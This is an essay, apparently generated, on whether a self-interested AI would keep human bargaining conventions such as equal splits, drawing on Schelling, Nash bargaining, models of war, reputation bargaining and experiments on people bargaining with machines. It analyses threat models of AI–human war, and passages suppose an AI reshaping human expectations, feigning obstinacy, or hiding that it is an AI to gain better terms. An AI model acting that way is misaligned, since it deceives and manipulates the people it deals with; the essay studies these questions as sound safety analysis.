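# Would a capable AI keep to human conventions, such as equal splits, when it bargains with humans?

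## What are focal points, and how could their absence lead to war?

A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because it stands out and each person expects the others to notice that it does. Focal points matter when parties would all gain from agreeing but their interests don't determine which agreement to make. For example, buyers and sellers split the difference, and armies halt at rivers. Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that humans and advanced AI systems will have no focal points in common and will end up fighting over resources that both would rather share. One reply is that an AI able to reason strategically would keep to human conventions even if it didn't care about them, because the humans it bargains with expect it to.

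### Schelling's puzzles

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of focal points in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its third chapter (Schelling, 1980) starts with a couple who lose each other in a department store and haven't agreed where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and so on without end. They need a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both.

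Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people. Asked to choose heads or tails, with a prize for matching, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York City if nothing had been arranged, a majority picked Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. The respondents lived in New Haven, which may have made Grand Central a more obvious choice. Asked to write the same positive number as everyone else, two-fifths wrote 1.

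Controlled experiments later confirmed this. *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) describes a series by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden in which pairs of participants tried to give the same answer. The chance that two people picked at random would match was 0.80 when they named a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. Participants who had no reason to match anyone agreed much less often. So the players who did well were looking for the answer that the other person would also be looking for, rather than giving the first one that came to mind.

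People can't find a focal point by logic alone. Suppose two travellers want to meet at one of two railway stations, and one station is more prominent. "Go to the prominent one" works if both travellers follow it, but as Janssen points out, so does "go to the one that isn't prominent", and a theory of rational choice needs some further principle to prefer one rule over the other. Schelling thought that people find focal points largely through imagination, and that what is prominent depends on who the people are. Ordinary people lost in a circular area might walk to its centre, but only mathematicians would try to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

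### Dividing 100 units

In those puzzles everyone wants the same thing, but in bargaining the players' interests also conflict. In one of Schelling's variants, two players win money only if they name the same side of a coin. Heads pays A $3 and B $2, and tails reverses the amounts. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. Those 15 accepted the smaller prize because choosing tails would probably have left them with nothing.

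The Nash demand game, which the mathematician John Nash devised, has the same structure with many more options. Two parties each demand a share of a total at the same time. If their demands add up to no more than the total, each gets what it demanded; otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose the total is 100 units and Jill demands 10. Jack's best demand is then 90, since 91 would get him nothing and 89 would leave a unit unclaimed. If Jack demands 90, Jill's best demand is 10, for the same reason. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so game theorists call this pair of demands a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to demands of x and 100 − x for any x between 0 and 100, so every division of the 100 units is an equilibrium.

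Even if the players are rational and know each other to be rational, this does not narrow down which division they will reach. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, the philosophers Alexander and Skyrms (1999) describe a Jack who demands 90 per cent because he expects Jill to demand 10, while Jill demands 75 because she expects Jack to demand 25. Each can support the guess with an endless, consistent chain of guesses about the other's guesses, but their demands add up to more than 100 per cent, so both get nothing. The players need something besides the payoffs to settle on one division.

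People nearly always claim half. When Schelling offered $100 on these terms, 36 of 40 respondents claimed $50, and two of the other four claimed $49 and $49.99. Alexander and Skyrms report that experimental subjects in the plain symmetric game always split equally.

If two parties are in exactly the same position, swapping them should not change the division, so their shares must be equal. The only equal split that divides the whole amount is 50-50. With a 60-40 split, the players would still have to settle who gets the 60. Schelling attributed the appeal of 50-50 more to this mathematical simplicity than to fairness, and thought that it survives when the parties can talk. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 appears likely to keep conceding.

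Equal splits may also be a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. In simulations by Alexander and Skyrms, this convention formed easily, though it was not the only stable outcome. Players divided ten dimes with random partners, and more successful strategies spread. About 62 per cent of 100,000 random starting points led to a population in which everyone demanded half. Most of the others led to a stable mixture in which some players demanded four dimes and others six. When players instead bargained only with neighbours on a grid and copied the most successful of them, over 99.5 per cent of runs ended in equal division.

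Equal splits also become less common when the parties differ in some visible way. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a version of the demand game in which two players pool four aces to win £10. When each held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half did. In Schelling's tax puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax between them without conferring, and most divided it 10 to 15. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most answers were even splits.

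Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue more generally that asymmetric bargaining problems may lack the natural focal points that symmetric ones have. In their example, the parties choose between an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, and an outcome worth 2 to each. Anyone who cares about the total prefers the first, and anyone who cares about the worse-off party prefers the second, so two negotiators could each follow a respectable principle and still fail to agree. Because humans and AI systems differ in many ways, this problem is the main reason to doubt that an equal split will be as obvious between them as between two students in a laboratory.

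### The bargaining model of war

In the demand game, both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. In a real dispute, each side has an outside option to fall back on if bargaining fails, and one such option is to fight.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever go to war. Because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it leads to. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30.

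Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes the cost as a fraction of what is in dispute, and that notation suits the case of an AI and humanity. Let the disputed resources add up to 1. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of the resources that the war destroys. The winner takes what is left, so war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI on average, and the AI will accept no smaller share. To the humans war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d). They must keep at least that much, which caps the AI's share at 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range, all the divisions that both parties prefer to war, therefore consists of the AI shares between

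p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Subtracting one end from the other leaves d. The room for a deal is exactly as large as the waste that the deal avoids.

If each side has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI a share between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leaves both better off than war. An equal split is in the middle of that range, but the range shifts as p changes and may no longer include an equal split.

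The result assumes that the parties agree about p, that neither likes to gamble, and that the resources are divisible. Even then, the model shows only that acceptable deals exist, not which one the parties will reach. Within the range of acceptable deals, they face the same difficulty as in the demand game, because each side's best claim depends on the other's. If the humans insist on 0.45, the AI does best to claim 0.55, and if they insist on 0.55, it does best to claim 0.45. But if the AI insists on 0.58 and the humans on 0.52, the claims exceed the total, so they fight and each can expect 0.4. Either side would have done better by giving way, which would have left the AI with 0.48 or the humans with 0.42.

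### Goldstein's three causes of war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this model to AI. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a 2024 preprint that the journal *AI and Society* published in July 2025, considers AI systems with goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power. The last condition limits the argument a good deal. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. With much stronger ones, Goldstein holds, strategic models of conflict stop applying, much as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. (Readers who check the algebra should know that Goldstein's text gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is the humans' payoff from war, and in the example above it would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.)

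Within those limits Goldstein finds three reasons to expect that bargaining could fail.

#### Information failures

If each side overestimates its own chance of winning, the range of possible deals can disappear. With d = 0.2, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.25. If each side puts its chance at 60 per cent, they can still settle. If each puts it at 70 per cent, both expect 0.56 from war, and no division gives both of them that much.

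Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between AIs and humans, because benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of victory, nobody has fought an AI before, and people cannot see how these systems reach their decisions. Humans may also refuse to believe that an AI could win. Goldstein suggests that AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently, but this fits poorly with Fearon's strict standard, under which rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. Fearon's own explanation requires private information and a reason to misrepresent it, namely that a side that looks stronger gets a better deal. Goldstein also includes bluffing, which fits this explanation.

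#### Power shifts

The other two causes are commitment problems, in which a deal that both parties prefer to war fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it. An AI that expects to grow stronger can promise to keep to its current share, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. The humans can foresee this and may prefer to fight while their odds are better.

Powell works out how large the shift has to be. Suppose that the AI's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ and then stay constant, and that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The humans are sure to prefer war now if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, because they would then lose more by waiting than fighting would destroy. If d = 0.2, the threshold for Δ is 0.25, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 exceeds it but a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 does not.

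Goldstein expects large jumps in AI capabilities, because they grow with data and computing power, sometimes appear abruptly, and may eventually grow faster as AI systems improve AI systems. Some of the things humans and AIs are most likely to bargain over would also shift power between them. Agreeing to an off-switch, for example, would make an AI weaker.

#### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third cause concerns limits on fighting. Once a war has begun, each side chooses whether to spare civilians and cities, where to stop, and which weapons to leave unused. Goldstein models these choices with a game called the stag hunt.

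| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4 each | AI 0, humans 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | AI 0.3, humans 0 | 0.1 each |

Mutual restraint and total war are both equilibria. Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a party that thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too.

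Focal points have often helped human enemies restrain themselves. Schelling's examples include coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits tend to work when both sides have similar things to lose, so that each can answer a breach in kind. Goldstein fears that an AI would have no civilians, cities or territory to set against human ones. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, and biological weapons might not affect it. Tit for tat has the same problem, since it requires knowing what counts as doing the same thing back. Goldstein's proposed remedies include giving AI systems their own territory and publishing lists of equivalents that match, say, each human city to a cluster of computers.

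It is debatable how much this explains. Powell mentions the stag hunt in a footnote and calls coordination failure at best a weak explanation of war without a convincing account of why the parties would end up with the outcome they both like less. Goldstein tries to provide that account by pointing to missing focal points, but these bear more directly on how a war escalates than on why it starts.

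### From limits on fighting to the division of resources

Goldstein does not argue that humans and AI would lack focal points for dividing resources, so that claim needs separate support.

Schelling treated the river between two armies and the $50 claim as examples of the same phenomenon. In *Bringing Law to the Table*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) examined negotiated settlements of territorial disputes between 1945 and 2000 and found that states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to secure favourable terms. They take this as a sign that clear legal principles give negotiators a focal point. Stastny and colleagues warn that AI systems trained separately may bring incompatible norms to the same bargain.

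But Goldstein's reasons do not apply to equal splits. An AI without cities cannot agree with humans to spare each other's cities, whereas half of a stock of computing power is the same amount for both sides. The parties might still disagree about what belongs in the total, or one might favor an equal split while the other favors shares in proportion to need, contribution or strength. They could also talk, which the players in most of Schelling's puzzles could not. Schelling expected focal points to have less influence once people can communicate, so lacking one is presumably less dangerous too.

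### Complying for advantage and complying from conviction

Whether an AI would share human focal points depends on what sharing one involves. Schelling noticed that the party a focal point disadvantages often accepts it simply because the other side expects them to, and they need not find the outcome fair. Isoni and colleagues draw a related distinction about equal splits in experiments. People may use equal splits as a cue for coordinating, or they may choose them because they dislike inequality, feel guilty about letting others down, or would find it painful to break a social norm. A 50-50 result alone doesn't show which of these motives produced it.

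Instrumental compliance means following a convention only because doing so serves one's other goals. Sincere compliance means following it because one values it, even when breaking it would bring a better outcome. If an AI plays the demand game against humans who will claim 50 of the 100 units, it claims 50 under either kind of compliance. If it then learns that these humans would settle for 30, it still claims 50 if its compliance is sincere, but claims 70 if its compliance is instrumental.

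So an AI could offer an equal split without valuing equality, as long as it predicted that humans would insist on one and it stood to lose by defying them. The reply to Goldstein's worry has to show that a capable AI would be in that position, and that peace could rest on a convention the AI keeps only for that reason.

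## Why would an AI that does not value fairness still offer an equal split?

The case for expecting an AI to keep to human conventions rests on three premises, none of which concerns what the AI values.

1. Humans expect certain splits, usually equal ones, and insist on them.
2. A strategically capable AI can predict this.
3. If bargaining fails, the AI loses more than it would by accepting the split that the humans insist on.

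The AI's best reply is therefore to claim exactly what the human convention leaves it, which is half when humans insist on half.

Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument, though each step comes from standard bargaining theory. Goldstein states the central step when discussing limits on war: once a party predicts that its opponent won't use nuclear weapons, its best response is not to use them either. But Goldstein doesn't ask whether an AI could adopt a human focal point for that reason alone.

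### Human insistence and AI prediction

People tend towards equal splits even when they can talk freely and have other cues to go on. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), pairs of players negotiated against a deadline over valuable objects laid out in space. The objects' positions did not affect their value, and in some games the layout suggested an unequal or inefficient division. The players still strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions that were as close to equal as possible.

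People also take less advantage of a strong bargaining position than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their fallbacks, the payoffs they would receive if they failed to agree. About a quarter of the time, one participant's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Participants responded less to differences in fallbacks than predicted. This is some support for the first premise, but a calculating AI whose fallback was worth more than half of the total would turn down an equal split, because the third premise would be false. Both experiments also matched people with other people, and people may treat a machine differently.

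The second premise doesn't require the AI itself to find an equal split obvious. Janssen describes two ways of choosing in a coordination game. A player using primary salience picks whatever comes to mind first, while a player using secondary salience picks whatever they expect to come to the other player's mind first. An AI to which 50-50 meant nothing could still choose it by secondary salience, because it would only need to predict what the people it is dealing with will think of. Human writing contains plenty of evidence about how people divide things, so a system trained on it should be able to make that prediction fairly easily.

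A very capable AI might find some principle of division more elegant than halving, but it would gain nothing by acting on a principle that the humans hadn't thought of. Janssen explains the problem with an example from the economist Michael Bacharach, in which two players win a prize if they pick the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that not everyone spots. If both players pick a yellow block, they match half the time. If both have spotted the wavy block, they can match every time by choosing it. So a player who has spotted it should choose it only if the other player is more likely than not to have spotted it too.

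### The best reply in a game over 100 units

Suppose an AI plays the Nash demand game over 100 units with a randomly chosen human. It predicts that the human will demand 50 with probability 0.7, 40 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.1. If the AI demands 50, the two demands never total more than 100, so it gets 50. If it demands 60, it gets its demand only when the human asks for 40 or less, which has a probability of 0.3, so it gets 18 on average.

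| AI's claim | Chance that the claims fit | AI's average return | Chance needed to beat a claim of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 50 | – |
| 51 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.71 |

A claim of 60 therefore does better than an equal split only if more than five in six humans would settle for 40 or less. The row for 51 is perhaps the most surprising. A selfish AI would have to be almost certain that the human would settle for 49 before asking for 51, because it would be risking 50 units to gain one.

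These figures assume that the AI gets nothing if bargaining fails. If it could get 40 units by fighting instead, the five in six would drop to one in two.

The same reasoning can lead the AI to claim less than half. If a quarter of humans insisted on 60 and the rest on 50, the AI would earn 37.5 on average by claiming 50 and 40 every time by claiming 40. Such an AI offers an equal split only because that is what humans usually expect.

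Unlike the two sides in the demand game, real negotiators can talk. Isoni and colleagues describe an argument of Schelling's that covers negotiations with a fixed deadline. Just before the deadline, there must be a last moment when each side makes its final claim and can't answer the other's. If both sides know which split would stand out at that moment, they can expect to end up with that split, and neither has reason to accept less earlier. Without a deadline, however, either side can hold out, hoping the other will tire first.

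### Holding out against someone who may never give in

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model this kind of stand-off. Two parties divide a total of 1 with no deadline. Each is probably rational, but there is a small chance that it is obstinate, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Neither party can tell which type it faces, so a rational party can pretend to be obstinate. Abreu and Gul mention that such fixed demands could come from a rule of thumb or a bargaining convention. The model therefore covers both people who insist on half as a matter of principle and people who only pretend to.

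Each party begins by naming the share it wants. If the shares add up to more than 1, both hold out until one concedes, and the one that concedes gets what the other's demand leaves. Each party has a rate of impatience, r, at which a payoff loses value to that party as it waits.

Compromise offers play no part in the stand-off because softening a demand amounts to conceding. A party that offers a compromise reveals that it isn't obstinate, and if offers can follow each other quickly, it will then give in almost at once to an opponent who might still be obstinate. Abreu and Gul take this argument from the game theorist Roger Myerson.

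How fast do rational parties concede? Suppose that the humans demand 0.5 and the AI demands 0.7. The AI could concede now and take 0.5. While it waits, it loses value at a rate of 0.5 times its impatience. If the humans concede first, it gets 0.7 and so gains 0.2. The AI is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the humans' rate of conceding, multiplied by 0.2, equals 0.5 times the AI's impatience. That rate is 2.5 times the AI's impatience. In general, if party i demands the share a_i and party j demands a_j, party i concedes at the rate

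r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

The formula for i's rate contains j's impatience because i has to concede at a rate that keeps j undecided between waiting and giving up. If i conceded faster, j would prefer to wait, and if i conceded more slowly, j would give up. The AI's rate is therefore 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, times the humans' impatience.

If both sides are equally impatient, the humans concede at a rate of 2.5r and the AI at 1.5r. Conceding faster makes the humans the stronger side. Only rational parties ever concede, so the higher the rate at which rational humans concede, the sooner the AI concludes that humans who are still holding out must be obstinate.

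Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate and payoffs lose 1 per cent of their value per day. If neither side conceded at the start, the humans would prove themselves obstinate by holding out for 184 days, while the AI would need 307 days. This can't be an equilibrium. On day 184 a rational AI would give up, because it would know that the humans never will. Rational humans would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly before day 184, but then they would no longer be conceding at the rate that made the AI willing to wait.

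Abreu and Gul show that both sides must finish building their reputations at the same moment. The slower side catches up by conceding immediately with some probability, so that if it doesn't concede, it looks more likely to be obstinate. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) gives a formula for that probability. If both sides have the same chance z of being obstinate, the AI concedes immediately with probability

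1 − z^(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 1 − z^0.4.

Even a very small chance that the humans are obstinate is enough to make the AI back down at once in most cases. It does so 84 per cent of the time when z is 1 per cent, and 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 per cent.

This supports the argument less than it might seem to. In this example, an AI that opens by claiming 0.7 still gets 0.5 on average, so it does no better or worse than if it had claimed half. Rational humans average about 0.47 instead of 0.5, because the AI sometimes holds out. The AI has a positive reason to claim half only if a stand-off does it more harm than delay alone, for example by risking violence.

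### Patience

The humans lose their advantage if the AI is patient enough. They concede at a rate of 2.5 times the AI's impatience and the AI concedes at a rate of 1.5 times the humans', so the AI becomes the stronger side once its impatience falls below 0.6 of theirs. If the AI is half as impatient as the humans and each side again has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, the humans must concede at once with a probability of about 54 per cent. A rational AI that demands 0.7 then gets about 0.61 on average.

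Abreu and Gul also work out what happens when obstinate types are very rare on both sides but could demand almost any share. Party i then receives close to

r_j / (r_i + r_j).

Equally patient parties get half each, but an AI half as impatient as the humans gets two-thirds, and one a tenth as impatient gets ten-elevenths. In this limiting case, it doesn't matter whether obstinate people mostly insist on half or on something else. Any equal split comes from equal patience, not from convention. I think this is a more serious problem for the argument than the AI's indifference to fairness.

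An AI might be more patient than the humans, since it doesn't age and might be content to wait for decades. But if its developers could shut it down or replace it within months, it would have good reason to settle quickly. Bargaining theory counts this as impatience, which covers any disadvantage of waiting, including the risk that something cuts the bargaining short.

Humans may also not know how patient the AI is, which would weaken their position. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* examines a bargainer who doesn't know which of two discount rates the opponent has. In its model, when obstinate types stick to their opening demands, the uninformed side gets almost exactly what it would get if it knew it faced the more patient opponent. So humans who only suspect that an AI is very patient might have to settle as though it were.

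Patience helps the AI only if the humans think it might be obstinate. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance of one party being obstinate falls to zero, with everything else fixed, the other party gets the largest share that any obstinate type on its side would demand. If the most that any obstinate human would demand is half, the humans get half, even against a more patient AI. An AI known to follow conventions only when it benefits would be in this weak position, because the humans could hold out, knowing it will eventually calculate that conceding is best, and so it would benefit from appearing to have principles.

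### How people behave in the model

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments. When they introduced obstinate types into the bargaining, participants imitated them, as predicted by the theory. Some bargainers instead opened with demands that gave the obstinate types what they wanted. On this argument, an AI would do the same with humans who insist on half.

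The participants also made aggressive demands more often, and took longer to agree, than the theory predicts. If humans hold out against an AI for longer than the model predicts, the AI gains too little by waiting for them to concede and does better to give in at once. But people who make aggressive demands too often may ask for more than half, and then the AI can't count on them to accept an equal split. Embrey and colleagues consider the model most useful where the process that produces obstinate behaviour is well established. Insistence on equal splits may be such a case, at least among people.

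The model's predictions also depend on stubborn types being unable to choose their demands. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets them choose their opening demand, but they still can't back down from it. A political leader, for example, may know before making a public demand that retreating from it would be ruinous at home. With this change, when stubborn types are rare, any feasible payoff for a rational party can occur in equilibrium, and so can a delay of any length.

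An AI that does not value fairness may still have reason to follow a convention such as an equal split, because people can draw different conclusions from different demands. A modest demand can work better than a greedier one if people take the modest demand as a sign of stubbornness and the greedier one as a sign of flexibility. For example, if people believe that someone who asks for exactly half won't accept less, but that someone who asks for 55 per cent is haggling, then asking for half is the stronger position. Schelling made much the same point about the negotiator who can hold firm at 50 per cent but not at 49.

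### Equal splits from symmetry

So far the AI has claimed half because humans insist on it. Humans might insist on it only because they care about fairness, and then the AI's behaviour would depend on a value it doesn't share. Janssen (2006) argues in *On the Strategic Use of Focal Points in Bargaining Situations* that symmetry can explain the appeal of an equal split even if the bargainers don't care about fairness.

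Two principles from Janssen's earlier overview show how this kind of explanation works. First, players should treat options alike if they can't tell them apart. In Bacharach's game, a player can aim for a yellow block but can't single out either of the two yellow blocks, so the player must be equally likely to pick either one. Second, if exactly one equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other, each player should play their part in it.

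For two players in identical positions, the first principle requires equal claims, and the second selects 50-50, the only equal division that wastes nothing. Two entirely selfish players who reason this way will therefore split the total equally.

Some evidence suggests that people respect symmetry in free-form bargaining. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested the assumptions behind several bargaining theories against experimental data, and symmetry was among those the data supported. Janssen suggests that experimenters separate coordination from fairness by paying more attention to the most common response than to the average. A focal point should produce a large cluster of identical answers, which an average can hide.

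Symmetry also depends on how the players describe the situation. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, call this description a frame. In their theory, a focal point must respect the symmetries in the frame, and players use a norm that isn't specific to the game to choose among the remaining possibilities. If the frame is "two parties and 100 units", an AI and humanity are interchangeable and should get half each. If it is "eight billion people and one computer system", they aren't interchangeable, so symmetry no longer favours an equal split between them, and an equal division per head would leave the AI with almost nothing.

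### Could the AI change what humans expect?

The argument treats human expectations as fixed, but an AI that can predict them may also be able to change them. If an AI persuaded humans to expect 40 units instead of 50, it would claim 60 and still be doing what they expected. This objection therefore weakens the case for an equal split more than it weakens the general claim about conventions.

A bargainer can change expectations by making a commitment. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) distinguish the "hard leverage" of commitment from the "soft leverage" of focal points, which works through what bargainers expect of each other. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from June 2026, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. The post concerns bargaining between AIs, but an AI could also use this ability against humans. If it could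 prove that it had bound itself to accept no less than 70 of 100 units, a selfish human would do best to take the remaining 30.

But the commitment gets the AI nothing if the human insists on half regardless. Committing to 70 per cent is better for the AI than claiming 50 per cent only if more than five in seven humans would give way. Humans can also commit themselves, through laws or public promises, and they might do so before they learn what the AI has done. In DiGiovanni's model, which doesn't assume that the parties will reach an equilibrium, they may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent and 70 per cent, and each then falls back on its outside option.

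The AI could also propose a new frame. It might argue, for example, that each side should receive a share in proportion to what it contributed. Janssen names the strategic use of frames as a subject for future research. The experiment with the four aces suggests that this could work, because unequal holdings made equal claims much less common. But humans would have reason to distrust a frame that favoured the party proposing it, and they could propose frames of their own.

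Changing humans' expectations would also take time, and the AI would lose by claiming more than half before they changed. In the example over 100 units, three in ten humans would settle for 40 or less, but claiming 60 is better for the AI than claiming half only if more than five in six would. If it claims 60 now to get humans used to the idea, it averages 18 units per bargain instead of 50, a loss of 32. Once every human accepts 40, it gains 10 per bargain. Even if the effort succeeds, the AI therefore needs more than three later bargains to make up for each one in which it claimed 60 too early. An AI that expects only a few more bargains would do better to claim half, but a patient one that expects thousands might well think the effort worthwhile.

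## Do people hold a machine to an equal split?

A calculating AI has reason to offer half only if people insist on something close to half, and most of the evidence that they do comes from people bargaining with each other. Experimenters have mostly used the ultimatum game to study how people bargain with machines. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The ultimatum game separately shows how much people offer and how little they will accept, whereas a claim in the Nash demand game shows only how much a person asks for.

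### How people treat each other

Proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer a substantial share of the money, and responders sometimes refuse. If responders cared only about money, they would take any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer almost nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several such meta-analyses and puts the average offer at 41.5 per cent. The most common offer is exactly half, and fewer than 4 per cent of offers are a tenth of the money or less.

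Responders will accept less than proposers usually offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis, reports that the lowest offer responders will accept averages 27 per cent, and that most refuse offers of 20 per cent or less. Schank and Miller find that refusals fall roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very common at the lowest offers to very rare at an equal split.

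This matters for a selfish proposer. Suppose the chance of acceptance is exactly twice the share offered, so that responders accept a quarter of the money half the time and accept half of it every time. A proposer who offers a share x then keeps 1 − x with probability 2x, for an average of

2x(1 − x).

The proposer earns the most on average by offering half. An equal split earns the proposer 0.5 of the total, while an offer of 40 per cent earns 0.48 on average and an offer of 25 per cent earns 0.375. So people refuse low offers about often enough to make an equal split the most profitable offer, even for a proposer who is indifferent to fairness. But the proposer loses very little by offering slightly less than half, since an offer of 45 per cent still earns 0.495. In the demand game, by contrast, asking for 51 units instead of 50 was a large gamble.

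### What people offer a machine

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could close a deal, and the points lost value over time. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't see their own label. People made every move, so the experiment measured responses to the label, not to an AI's behaviour.

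An equal three-way division gives each player 4 points. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers averaged 3.333 points to the human and 2.386 to the supposed AI. Across all rounds in mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled human. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. They earned less even in deals that all three accepted, and the gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds.

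Whom the AI was supposed to be working for also made little difference. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described independent AI agents and £0.148 when they described AIs to which people had delegated their decisions. A result from two-player deals fits less well. People kept 5.37 points with a partner labelled AI and 5.26 with one labelled human, but this difference is too small to be confident about.

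People also offer less to a real AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied 78 people in Osaka who divided 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The players took turns making up to three offers, and delay reduced what both received. The first proposer lost less from delay, so two purely selfish players would have agreed on an opening offer of 16 points. On average, people offered 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI, which is still far more than 16.

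People proposed an exactly equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to humans, but in only 9 of 130 to the AI. This drop mostly doesn't show in the averages, so Janssen's advice to look for clusters of identical answers is useful here.

The average offer was 38.3 when the AI's points could count towards another participant's pay, almost the same as when nobody received them. This suggests that people didn't offer the AI less simply because it couldn't spend the money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar discount when ChatGPT decided on behalf of a real participant, who received the payoff. Ultimatum offers averaged 4.81 when the person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would, about 6 per cent less.

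The same experiment included a pure coordination game, in which 69 per cent of people made the most common choice with a human partner and 60 per cent did with ChatGPT. In the stag hunt, which Goldstein uses to model restraint in war, 76 per cent cooperated with a human and 70 per cent with ChatGPT. People seem somewhat less willing to rely on a shared expectation when their partner is a machine.

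Some experiments find no discount. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues had 500 people distribute resources to human and AI agents that had supposedly estimated numbers of dots. People treated the two kinds of agent similarly and favoured whichever had made the same judgement as they had. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that players generally didn't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, people who were left uncertain whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards a person. An AI that could hide that it is an AI would therefore have some reason to do so.

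Conversation may also help. The players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment could communicate only by moving around a grid of possible divisions. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat with GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A single conversation before play raised cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. But the players did not have to divide anything, and someone may cooperate with a machine and still think it should get the smaller share.

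### What people refuse from a machine

Early evidence suggested that people tolerate low offers more readily from machines than from other people. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) recounts their argument that a computer's offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* repeats the usual reading of such results, that people refuse significantly fewer offers when they believe a computer made them.

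Newer studies don't show this leniency. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing repeated ultimatum games refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than from a human. Dvorak and colleagues' participants set a slightly higher minimum for offers from ChatGPT than for offers from humans, 4.17 against 4.12. The difference is just over 1 per cent and would be hard to detect in a smaller sample.

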